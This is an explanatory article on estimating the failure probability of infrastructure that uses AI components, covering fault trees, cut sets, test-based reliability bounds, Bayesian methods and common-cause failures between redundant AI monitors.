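# Estimating the Failure Probability of Infrastructure That Relies on AI Components

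## What fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment calculate

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured estimate of what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is and what would follow. Engineers use it for failures that are too rare to count, such as accidents at nuclear power plants. Much of the calculation uses fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system failure back to the component failures that can cause it. Power grids, water works and transport systems are now adding AI components, whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from hand-written rules. To estimate how often such a system will fail, an engineer has to place each AI component in the fault tree and assign it a probability of failure. The arithmetic is old and fairly simple, and most of the difficulty with AI comes from the numbers that go into it.

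### Where AI sits in infrastructure

Regulators are still finding out how much AI utilities use. New York's utility regulator opened an audit of the state's electric, gas and water companies on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Each company had 60 days to file an inventory of every AI system in its operations, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of coverage by the trade outlet Utility Dive. Some uses are already public. New York utilities run models that predict outages and electricity use, the New York Power Authority has applied AI to drone footage to manage vegetation, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers.

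California's grid operator has tested AI closer to the control room, in a pilot where large language models help manage and coordinate requests for planned maintenance on grid equipment (Mainzer 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the tool is meant to assist operators, and that the grid operator first set out to measure whether it reduces the time they spend reviewing outages. That is a sensible business measure, but a risk analyst can't use it in a fault tree, which requires an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

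*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives a broader view of where AI fits in industrial control systems. It follows the usual division of these systems into levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and business software at the top. Near the bottom, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Higher up, models search sensor data for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations. Large language models are mostly in the business layers. The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones, so its table doesn't show how many are in operation. The same caution applies to the Texas grid operator ERCOT's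 *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which describes what machine learning can do for forecasts and for real-time advice to control-room staff.

Transport uses machine learning too, most visibly in self-driving vehicles. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in.

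For risk assessment, how an AI system's output is used matters more than the number of AI systems. If a demand forecast goes to an operator who compares it with other forecasts, a bad one does harm only when the operator also fails to notice. A model inside a local controller may act on equipment directly. These two cases belong in different places in a fault tree and can give very different failure estimates even when the models are equally reliable. Poor records are another obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. An engineer who cannot reconstruct a failure will also struggle to attribute it to a particular part of the system.

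### The three questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for about half a century. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the agency, defines PRA by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

An analyst lists scenarios for what can go wrong. Each scenario starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation such as a loss of coolant, a fire or an earthquake, and ends in some level of damage. The analyst chooses the endpoint to suit the decision at hand. In the nuclear industry, a Level 1 PRA stops at the condition of the reactor core, a Level 2 PRA goes on to the radioactive material that escapes, and a Level 3 PRA covers the effects outside the plant. A grid analyst could similarly stop at a wrong dispatch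 instruction, a line out of service, or customers without power.

Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency or a probability, and the two are easy to confuse. A frequency is the average number of events per unit of time, usually a year. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how likely an event is, such as a pump failing to start. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but they need not be evenly spaced, and two could happen in the same winter.

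Pumps, valves and relays fail often enough to leave records. A PRA combines those records with a model of how the parts fit together to estimate the likelihood of a failure that may never have happened. Siu and colleagues argue that simply dividing the number of accidents by years of operation treats all plants as interchangeable, but plants differ in design and site, and their owners have changed them in response to earlier accidents and studies.

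Fault trees are older than PRA. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) traces them to a study of a ballistic missile at Bell Labs in the 1960s. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the work to 1961 and identifies its subject as the missile's launch control system. Farmer proposed the general framework for nuclear plants in 1967. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied it, with improvements, in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear power plant.

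The 1975 study earned its reputation partly by challenging priorities in plant design. Designers had concentrated on the break of a large pipe, which the plant was required to withstand. The study found that a small break could matter more to overall risk. It also drew attention to human error, to equipment that nobody had classed as safety equipment, and to single causes that disable several duplicate components at once. These findings depend on the ranking of scenarios, not on the accuracy of the final number. A ranking can stay correct despite considerable error in the inputs, as long as the errors do not fall mainly on one kind of part.

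Siu and colleagues insist that the number a risk assessment produces is not a prediction. They compare it to rolling two fair dice, where seven is the most likely total but comes up only one time in six, and rolling a two does not refute the calculation. Similarly, an accident that follows an improbable scenario does not by itself prove the assessment wrong. This is reasonable, but it also means that a single accident can seldom show whether an assessment was good.

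### Event trees

An event tree sets out the scenarios that can follow one initiating event. The analyst writes the initiating event on the left, then splits the path at each protective system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. Each complete path from left to right is one scenario. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path.

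Take the plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that its backup generators fail to start on 1 occasion in 100, and that when they fail, the crew cannot restore outside power in time on 1 occasion in 10. The tree has three endings:

- The generators start: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 per year.
- The generators fail and the crew restores power in time: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00045 per year.
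- The generators fail and the crew does not restore power in time: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 per year.

The frequencies add up to the original 0.05, as they must. The bad ending occurs on average once every 20,000 years, an interval too long for anyone to observe. The figure is useful for comparing this ending with others, such as the bad endings of other event trees for the same plant.

Each branch probability is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier branches. The 1 in 10 figure is the chance of failing to restore power given that the generators have already failed. If a storm took out the power lines and flooded the generators, the crew is working in that storm, and a failure rate from calm-weather drills would be too low.

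### Fault trees

The analyst needs a probability that the generators fail for the event tree, and usually gets it from a fault tree. An event tree works forward from a disturbance to its outcomes, while a fault tree works back from one failure, called the top event, to its causes. The failures at the bottom of the fault tree are called basic events, and the analyst assigns them probabilities without breaking them down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event.

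An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, so it represents parts that the system cannot do without. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all of its inputs fail, so it represents parts that back each other up. A voting gate covers the cases in between, such as a set of three sensors that still works after one fails but not after two.

Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the gates with a small computer system that has one bus (the channel that connects the parts), two processors, three memory units and one power supply. The system fails if the bus fails or if both computing units fail, so the tree has an OR gate near the top with an AND gate beneath it. A computing unit fails if its processor fails, if the power supply fails, or if at least two of the three memory units fail.

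The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from a diagram like this. A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event makes it insufficient. Jahanian describes a standard procedure for finding minimal cut sets, called MOCUS. The analyst starts a table with the top event as its only entry and keeps replacing each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same row, because all of them have to happen, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When only basic events remain, every row is a cut set, and the analyst deletes any row that contains all of another row's events plus others.

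This leaves six minimal cut sets for the computer system: the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three possible pairs of memory units. Even without probabilities, the list shows that losing either the bus or the power supply brings down the system, although its designer duplicated nearly everything else.

The power supply also shows why analysts have to find the cut sets before multiplying probabilities. It appears twice in the diagram, once under each computing unit. Suppose that it fails with probability 0.01 and that nothing else ever fails. Each computing unit then fails with probability 0.01, and an analyst who multiplied the two at the AND gate would get 0.0001. The correct probability that both units fail is 0.01, which is 100 times higher, because one failed power supply stops both. Cut sets prevent this error only if the analyst has included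 the shared part in the tree.

### The formulas

For an AND gate with two inputs, the general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The second factor is the awkward one, because it requires knowing how B behaves when A has already failed. If the two are independent, A's failure makes B's neither more nor less likely, and the factor reduces to P(B). For any number of independent inputs with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the gates become:

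- AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails. The probability that every input works is (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ), so the gate's failure probability is 1 minus that product. When all the input probabilities are small, the sum p₁ + … + pₙ is close to this failure probability. The sum is never too low, so analysts often use it as a cautious shortcut.

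The analyst first assigns a value to each basic event. For some parts, this is a fixed probability of failing on each demand, meaning each occasion when the part has to work. For others, the analyst calculates it from a failure rate per hour. Jahanian gives the example of a safety shutdown system with two valves, either of which can contain the hazard. Each valve fails at a rate of 1.5 per million hours, and staff test it once a year. A fault that appears between tests stays hidden until the next one, on average for about half a year, so the chance of finding the valve broken at a random moment is roughly half the yearly failure probability, or 0.0066.

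The same system has two paths for detecting the hazard, one with two sensors and a logic unit, the other with a sensor and a relay. It fails if both detection paths fail or if both valves fail, which gives seven minimal cut sets. Jahanian's total for the top event is 0.000045. The pair of valves alone contributes 0.000043, about 95 per cent, so better sensors would hardly change the result. The valve figure is one valve's failure probability, 0.0066, multiplied by itself. This assumes that the valves fail independently, which is the assumption most open to challenge in the calculation because the valves are identical and have the same yearly test interval.

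### Ten functions and two monitors

For example, a hypothetical utility's control system has ten AI functions, such as forecasting electricity demand, forecasting wind and solar output, detecting equipment faults and recommending dispatch. Each function fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Two more AI components monitor the output of the ten functions, and each monitor misses 5 per cent of the errors. Each demand on the system uses all ten functions. The top event occurs when at least one function fails and both monitors miss the failure.

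The ten functions sit under an OR gate because the system needs all of them. A failure like this, which any one of several faults can cause, is called disjunctive. The two monitors sit under an AND gate because one alert monitor is enough to catch the error. A final AND gate joins the two halves. If all the events are independent, the calculation is short.

| Event | Calculation | Probability per demand |
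|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten functions fails | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 0.00996 |
| Both monitors miss the error | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Top event | 0.00996 × 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

The tree has ten minimal cut sets, one for each function. Each consists of that function failing and both monitors missing it. A single cut set has probability 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0000025, and the ten add up to 0.000025 again. Adding the probabilities is a shortcut that works well here because they are all small.

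The OR gate raises the failure probability about tenfold, since ten functions that are each 99.9 per cent reliable are together 99.0 per cent reliable. With 100 such functions, the combined reliability would drop to 90.5 per cent, and with 1,000, most demands would include at least one failure. The monitors then reduce the failure probability by a factor of 400. The final figure is low almost entirely because of them, and specifically because of the step that multiplies 0.05 by 0.05.

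A probability of 0.000025 means one undetected failure in about 40,000 demands, so whether it is a good result depends on how often the system has to work. A system that faces one demand an hour would have such a failure every four to five years on average. At one demand every five minutes, it would have two or three a year. Without the monitors, the hourly system would have about 87 undetected failures a year.

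The result depends on the rates, the dependence between failures, and the completeness of the tree. An error in the functions' failure rate changes the result almost proportionally. If the functions really fail on 1 demand in 100, the probability of the top event rises nearly tenfold, to 0.00024. An error in the monitors' miss rate counts twice when it applies to both monitors, so the top event would be four times as likely if the true rate were 10 per cent instead of 5.

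Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components assumes that the failures are independent. The figure of 0.0025 therefore assumes that an error missed by one monitor is no harder than average for the other to catch. Two monitors built on the same model or trained on the same data could well miss the same errors. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and the formula for independent failures leaves it out.

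A fault tree is complete if it includes all the important ways the system can fail. Siu and colleagues concede that analysts leave out some scenarios because nobody knows of them yet, and that the thousands of sequences in a nuclear PRA reduce this gap but don't close it. The ten-function tree has no event for an attacker who tampers with the data that functions and monitors both read, or for an operator who ignores a correct warning after a run of false alarms. CISA and its partners list manipulated data and distracting alarm errors among the known risks of AI in control systems. Omitting an event has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero. If one omitted path led to an undetected failure on 1 demand in 10,000, the true probability of the top event would be about 0.000125, five times the calculated figure, and no amount of further testing of the ten functions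 and two monitors would reveal the difference.

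## Estimating the failure rate of an AI component from tests

In the ten-function example, each AI function fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and each monitor misses 5 per cent of errors. For a real system, an engineer has to estimate these numbers. Estimates for a valve usually come from the records of other valves, but estimates for a trained model come mostly from tests, and the amount of testing limits what an engineer can conclude.

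### Why hardware has usable failure rates

The shutdown valve in Jahanian's example fails at a rate of 1.5 per million hours. An operator can estimate such a rate by pooling the histories of many valves of the same type. A thousand valves in service for a year add up to 8.8 million valve-hours, and about 13 would fail, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. Pooling works because valves wear and break at different times, and because next year's valves will be much like this year's.

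Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that its faults are present from the start, and that a program is either right or wrong on a given input. Its failures look random because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The same reasoning applies to a trained model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's failure probability as its long-run share of wrong responses when inputs arrive as often as they do in operation. In symbols:

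P(failure) = Σ P(x) × w(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that the model receives x in service, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

Retraining changes w(x), and it may fix failures on some inputs while causing failures on others. A new season or a new city changes P(x). A thousand copies of a model all have the same w(x), so they share the same faults. Running the copies in a thousand substations tests the model on more inputs, but the resulting record applies only to that version of the model.

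Mechanical engineers also have safety margins. If a beam holds twice its working load in a test, they can be fairly sure it will hold the working load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that this inference is rarely valid for software. A small change in the input can change the output abruptly, and failures come more from particular combinations of events than from excessive levels of a measurable stress.

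### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a component fails each test with probability p, that the tests are independent, and that engineers run n of them without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the engineers can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

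(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability after n clean tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
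| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a component with a failure rate at or above the limit would complete the tests without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that the component's failure rate is below the limit.

A component's true failure rate therefore has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A component that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such test runs. If the engineers see one failure and leave the component as it is, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need some 4,700 tests in all to support the same claim. If they retrain it to remove the fault, they have a new component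 and strictly should start testing again. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it hasn't.

In the ten-function example, each function would need about 3,000 clean tests. To show that a monitor misses no more than 5 per cent of errors, engineers would need to see it catch 59 errors in a row. At least one function fails on about 1 per cent of demands, so 59 errors would take around 5,900 demands to appear. Engineers could plant artificial errors to save time, but those may be easier to catch than real ones. Confirming the whole system's failure probability of 0.000025 by testing it directly would take 120,000 clean demands, or nearly 14 years at one demand an hour.

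All these figures assume independent tests, but consecutive hours on a power grid are not independent. For example, three thousand hourly forecasts cover only 125 days, perhaps a single summer.

### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where some computers must fail far less often than 1 time in 1,000. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If engineers tested one copy, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but the engineers would still have seen only one failure, which is a poor basis for an estimate.

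Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing reveals the frequent faults first, and the ones that remain are progressively rarer. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

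Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers can confirm independence only by measuring how often the versions fail together, and that this rate is too low to measure.

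Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to about 16 months. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control, but some grid software receives inputs this rarely, such as a model that forecasts the next day's demand. They also cautioned that such systems usually need more time per input, and that testers must still decide whether each answer is right. Ten years of records also cover only about 3,650 days, so testing a forecasting model on millions of days would require using mostly invented ones.

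Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a program is to keep running after a period without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

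They also asked whether a development method's record could fill the gap. If a method has produced a good enough program in all n of its past uses, the same reasoning gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. For ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92 per cent.

Some systems do need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of critical aircraft systems, which were required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure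 probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

Many readers took that figure, or one close to it, as a general limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated test runs possible, and the doubt had partly shifted to questions such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but elsewhere describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

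These arguments matter more when a design relies more heavily on the AI component. If staff check a maintenance tool's advice, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, and a few thousand tests can support that. If the component is the last barrier before an accident, it needs a much lower failure rate, which testing alone probably can't support.

### Combining tests with prior evidence

The 3/n limit uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more, for example from simulations or similar products, and Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge. They describe their initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which they can rarely justify in full.

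Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) have the assessor state only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

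Let ε be the engineering target, θ the prior confidence that the component meets it, and p the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If no failures occur, the worst prior has only two points. It puts weight θ on a good component that only just meets the target, and the remaining 1 − θ on a bad one whose rate is barely above p, because that is the bad component that tests find hardest to expose. After n clean tests, the odds that the component is good are

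θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence, these odds have to reach 19 to 1. If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence starts at 9 to 1 and has to roughly double the odds, which takes about 830 clean tests. An assessor with 10 per cent prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs about 5,700. The 3/n rule gives about 3,000 for both assessors.

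Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Under the classical calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The requirement drops to 69 million miles with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10 per cent prior confidence.

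The reduction in required test miles comes entirely from the prior, so the prior needs good evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple conventional safety systems that back up the learned ones and that engineers can verify by established methods. An assessor has much less reason for 90 per cent confidence in a model without such a backup. The method also cannot justify a claim better than the engineering target, however many miles are driven without a failure. Failures greatly increase the mileage required. For one of their claims, a single fatality raises it to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior.

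### Updates and incomplete records

An update makes it uncertain whether the old test record still applies. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million fatality-free miles whose developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the calculation for the old version started with 90 per cent prior confidence that it met its target, and the calculation for the new version replaces that with the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

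A similar problem arises when an AI component's operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving in their example and 9 per cent of summer driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because it can't settle the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. A utility that has tested a model in mild weather and wants to rely on it in storms is moving from easier conditions to harder ones, so it would struggle to justify the same 90 per cent confidence.

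An assessor's confidence can also depend on whether the failure log records the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by missing a danger. If the log contains one failure but doesn't show which kind it was, a conservative assessor loses confidence in the monitor but regains it after enough operation without further failures. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the same assessor's confidence can drop to zero and stay there. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, in which case a single false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good.

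An assessor with a vague log may therefore end up more confident than one with a detailed log, and Salako and Muhammad conclude that vague records can make a supposedly cautious claim dangerously optimistic. The permanent zero after one false alarm is an extreme result, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. The study's targets are illustrative, but the advice to record the kind of failure as well as the count doesn't depend on them.

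Salako and Muhammad also describe how hard it can be to tell whether a monitor was right. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without it, usually in simulation. The same problem arises when a grid monitor blocks a dispatch instruction.

### Test conditions

A component's average failure rate depends on the conditions it meets. For example, a component might fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary demands but on 1 in 10 demands during storms.

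| Share of demands in storms | Calculation | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 5 per cent | 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0051 |

The component is identical in both rows, but its failure rate is more than four times as high in the second. Storms cause 91 per cent of the failures in the first row and 98 per cent in the second.

Suppose that engineers run 3,000 tests, all in ordinary weather. The component has a 74 per cent chance of passing them all, in which case the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. That limit applies only to ordinary weather. In a region where 5 per cent of demands occur during storms, the true failure rate is five times the limit. Running 100 tests in storms would reveal the problem by producing about ten failures, whereas even 30,000 tests in ordinary weather would not. Storms can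 also make several components fail at once, which a single component's average failure rate cannot show.

### Estimates by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, handle this by keeping a separate estimate for each situation. Engineers divide the operating conditions into combinations such as "rain, low wind, night" and count the successes and failures in each one. Each pair of counts defines a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1 that becomes narrower as evidence builds up. With r successes and s failures, the expected success rate is

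(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 represent a weak starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely. Their effect on the estimate is large after two or three observations but shrinks to almost nothing after thousands. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possibilities. If the system was 80 per cent likely to have been in rain when it failed, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure towards rain and 0.2 towards the alternative. To get an overall estimate, engineers weight each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs.

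In the storm example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 test demands occur in storms, and that the component fails ten times in storms and once otherwise. The formula gives failure rates of about 0.108 in storms and 0.0002 otherwise. A utility that expects storms to make up 5 per cent of demands can combine these rates without running new tests, which gives an average of 0.0056, compared with a true figure of 0.0051.

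Herd and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated component with eight situations and known failure rates. Over 5,000 simulated operating cycles, the estimates moved towards the true values but stayed less certain for rare situations. The simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold.

The more informative experiment used an image-recognition model trained to detect people, vehicles and other objects in photographs of roads. Across all conditions, the model detected 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 0.653.

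| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall rate is a poor guide to performance in fog, even though it comes from nearly 25,000 observations. The fog estimate uses only 22 people, and its beta distribution puts the success rate between about 0.10 and 0.44. That whole range is still below the rate for clear days. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats each person as an independent trial, while people in the same photograph share its lighting and fog. These rates also apply to single photographs. A vehicle's camera usually captures a person in many successive images, so the rates do not measure the chance that the vehicle never detects that person.

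Herd and colleagues also varied the starting assumption. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic left the clear-day estimate at 0.650 but raised the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. They then deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as fog. Even a small amount of mislabelling made the model look noticeably better in fog than it was. A utility with mislabelled weather records could therefore miss the weakness that the method is meant to find.

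The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest grouping related situations. They also note that the method never discounts old evidence, so it can produce overconfident estimates if the model's performance drifts. The method counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away, and it covers only the situations that someone thought to define. So far they have applied it to single components, not to chains of them.

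### Confining a learned controller

An engineer can also reduce the number of situations a component could meet. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a PSAM 18 conference paper, discusses a machine-learning controller in the chemical industry that, once trained, worked perfectly at maintaining the level of a tank, which a conventional controller could not do. For a nuclear plant, Bye suggests limiting such a controller's inputs and outputs, testing it for that use, and relying on separate safety systems if it fails.

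Confinement shortens the list of inputs x in the failure-probability formula, so tests can cover more of the list, but a given claim still requires the same number of tests. Bye notes that AI engineers may call 94 per cent accuracy good, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, about 60,000 times lower than the 6 per cent failure rate of such a component. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A simulator that ran one test per second would finish in 35 days, and the claim would then depend on how well the simulator matches the tank.

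Bye's proposal therefore depends heavily on the backup systems. If a conventional shutdown system can handle any failure of the controller, the controller may need only moderate reliability, which ordinary testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recommended a similar approach in 1993. It also suits a field in which, according to nuclear regulators, no method yet exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. Bye offers a framework but no test data, and leaves open how an engineer would establish that a system is confined. A hidden link between the controller and its backup, such as a shared level sensor, would undermine the argument.

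## Calculating system risk when failures are dependent

The estimated failure probability of the ten-function system, 0.000025, assumes that components fail independently, so it could be wrong even if the failure rates of all twelve components were known exactly. Dependence between failures can make the true probability higher or lower, depending on which gate it affects.

### Opposite effects at the two gates

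When inputs fail on the same demands rather than independently, the failure probability falls at an OR gate and rises at an AND gate. If the ten functions always fail together, the probability that at least one fails drops from 0.00996 to 0.001. If the two monitors always miss the same errors, the second adds no protection, and the probability that both miss an error rises from 0.0025 to 0.05.

| Ten functions | Two monitors | Top event per demand |
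|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 0.000025 |
| Always fail together | Independent | 0.0000025 |
| Independent | Always miss the same errors | 0.0005 |
| Always fail together | Always miss the same errors | 0.00005 |

The last row could describe a utility that runs all ten functions on one model and both monitors on another. Its result is only twice the independent figure because the two effects partly cancel. The result doesn't reflect how severe the failures are, since the top event counts the loss of one function or of all ten as a single failure. Each function still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but an operator who could have worked around one bad forecast now loses all ten functions at once.

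Assuming independence at the OR gate overstates the risk by at most a factor of ten here. At the AND gate it can understate the risk by a factor of 20, and that factor grows as the components become more reliable. Most work on dependence concerns backups because they sit under AND gates.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common-cause failures, which can come from a flood, a wrong calibration or a bad software update, is the beta-factor model. It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also fails its duplicates. If each of two components fails with probability q, then

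P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both components fail, and the second is the probability that they fail separately. For the monitors, q is 0.05. With a beta factor of 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and separate misses contribute 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. About 1.16% of errors therefore get past both monitors, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently, which makes the top event about 4.6 times as likely.

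The same beta factor raises the probability of joint failure by a larger multiple when the individual components are more reliable. The table compares the monitors with the two shutdown valves in Jahanian's example, which each fail with probability 0.0066.

| Beta factor | Both monitors miss | Increase | Both valves fail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | none | 0.000043 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 1.2 times | 0.00011 | 2.5 times |
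| 0.05 | 0.0048 | 1.9 times | 0.00037 | 8.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 2.8 times | 0.00069 | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 0.0116 | 4.6 times | 0.0013 | 31 times |

With a beta factor of 0.1, independent failures account for about 5 per cent of the calculated probability that both valves fail. An engineer who wants a safer pair should therefore look for causes of failure that the valves share, since making each valve slightly more reliable would help much less.

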